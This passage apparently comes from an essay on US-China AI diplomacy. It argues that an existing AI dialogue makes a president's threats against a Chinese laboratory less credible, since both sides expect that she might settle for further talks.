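If Chinese leaders don't expect an offer of talks, it can end a crisis without having weakened the original threat, because they believed the threat until the offer came. But the AI dialogue already exists, so if a president now threatened a Chinese laboratory, they could guess that she might later settle for another round of talks, and they would discount the threat from the start. She could also foresee that option, and might threaten more freely because backing down would do her less political damage.
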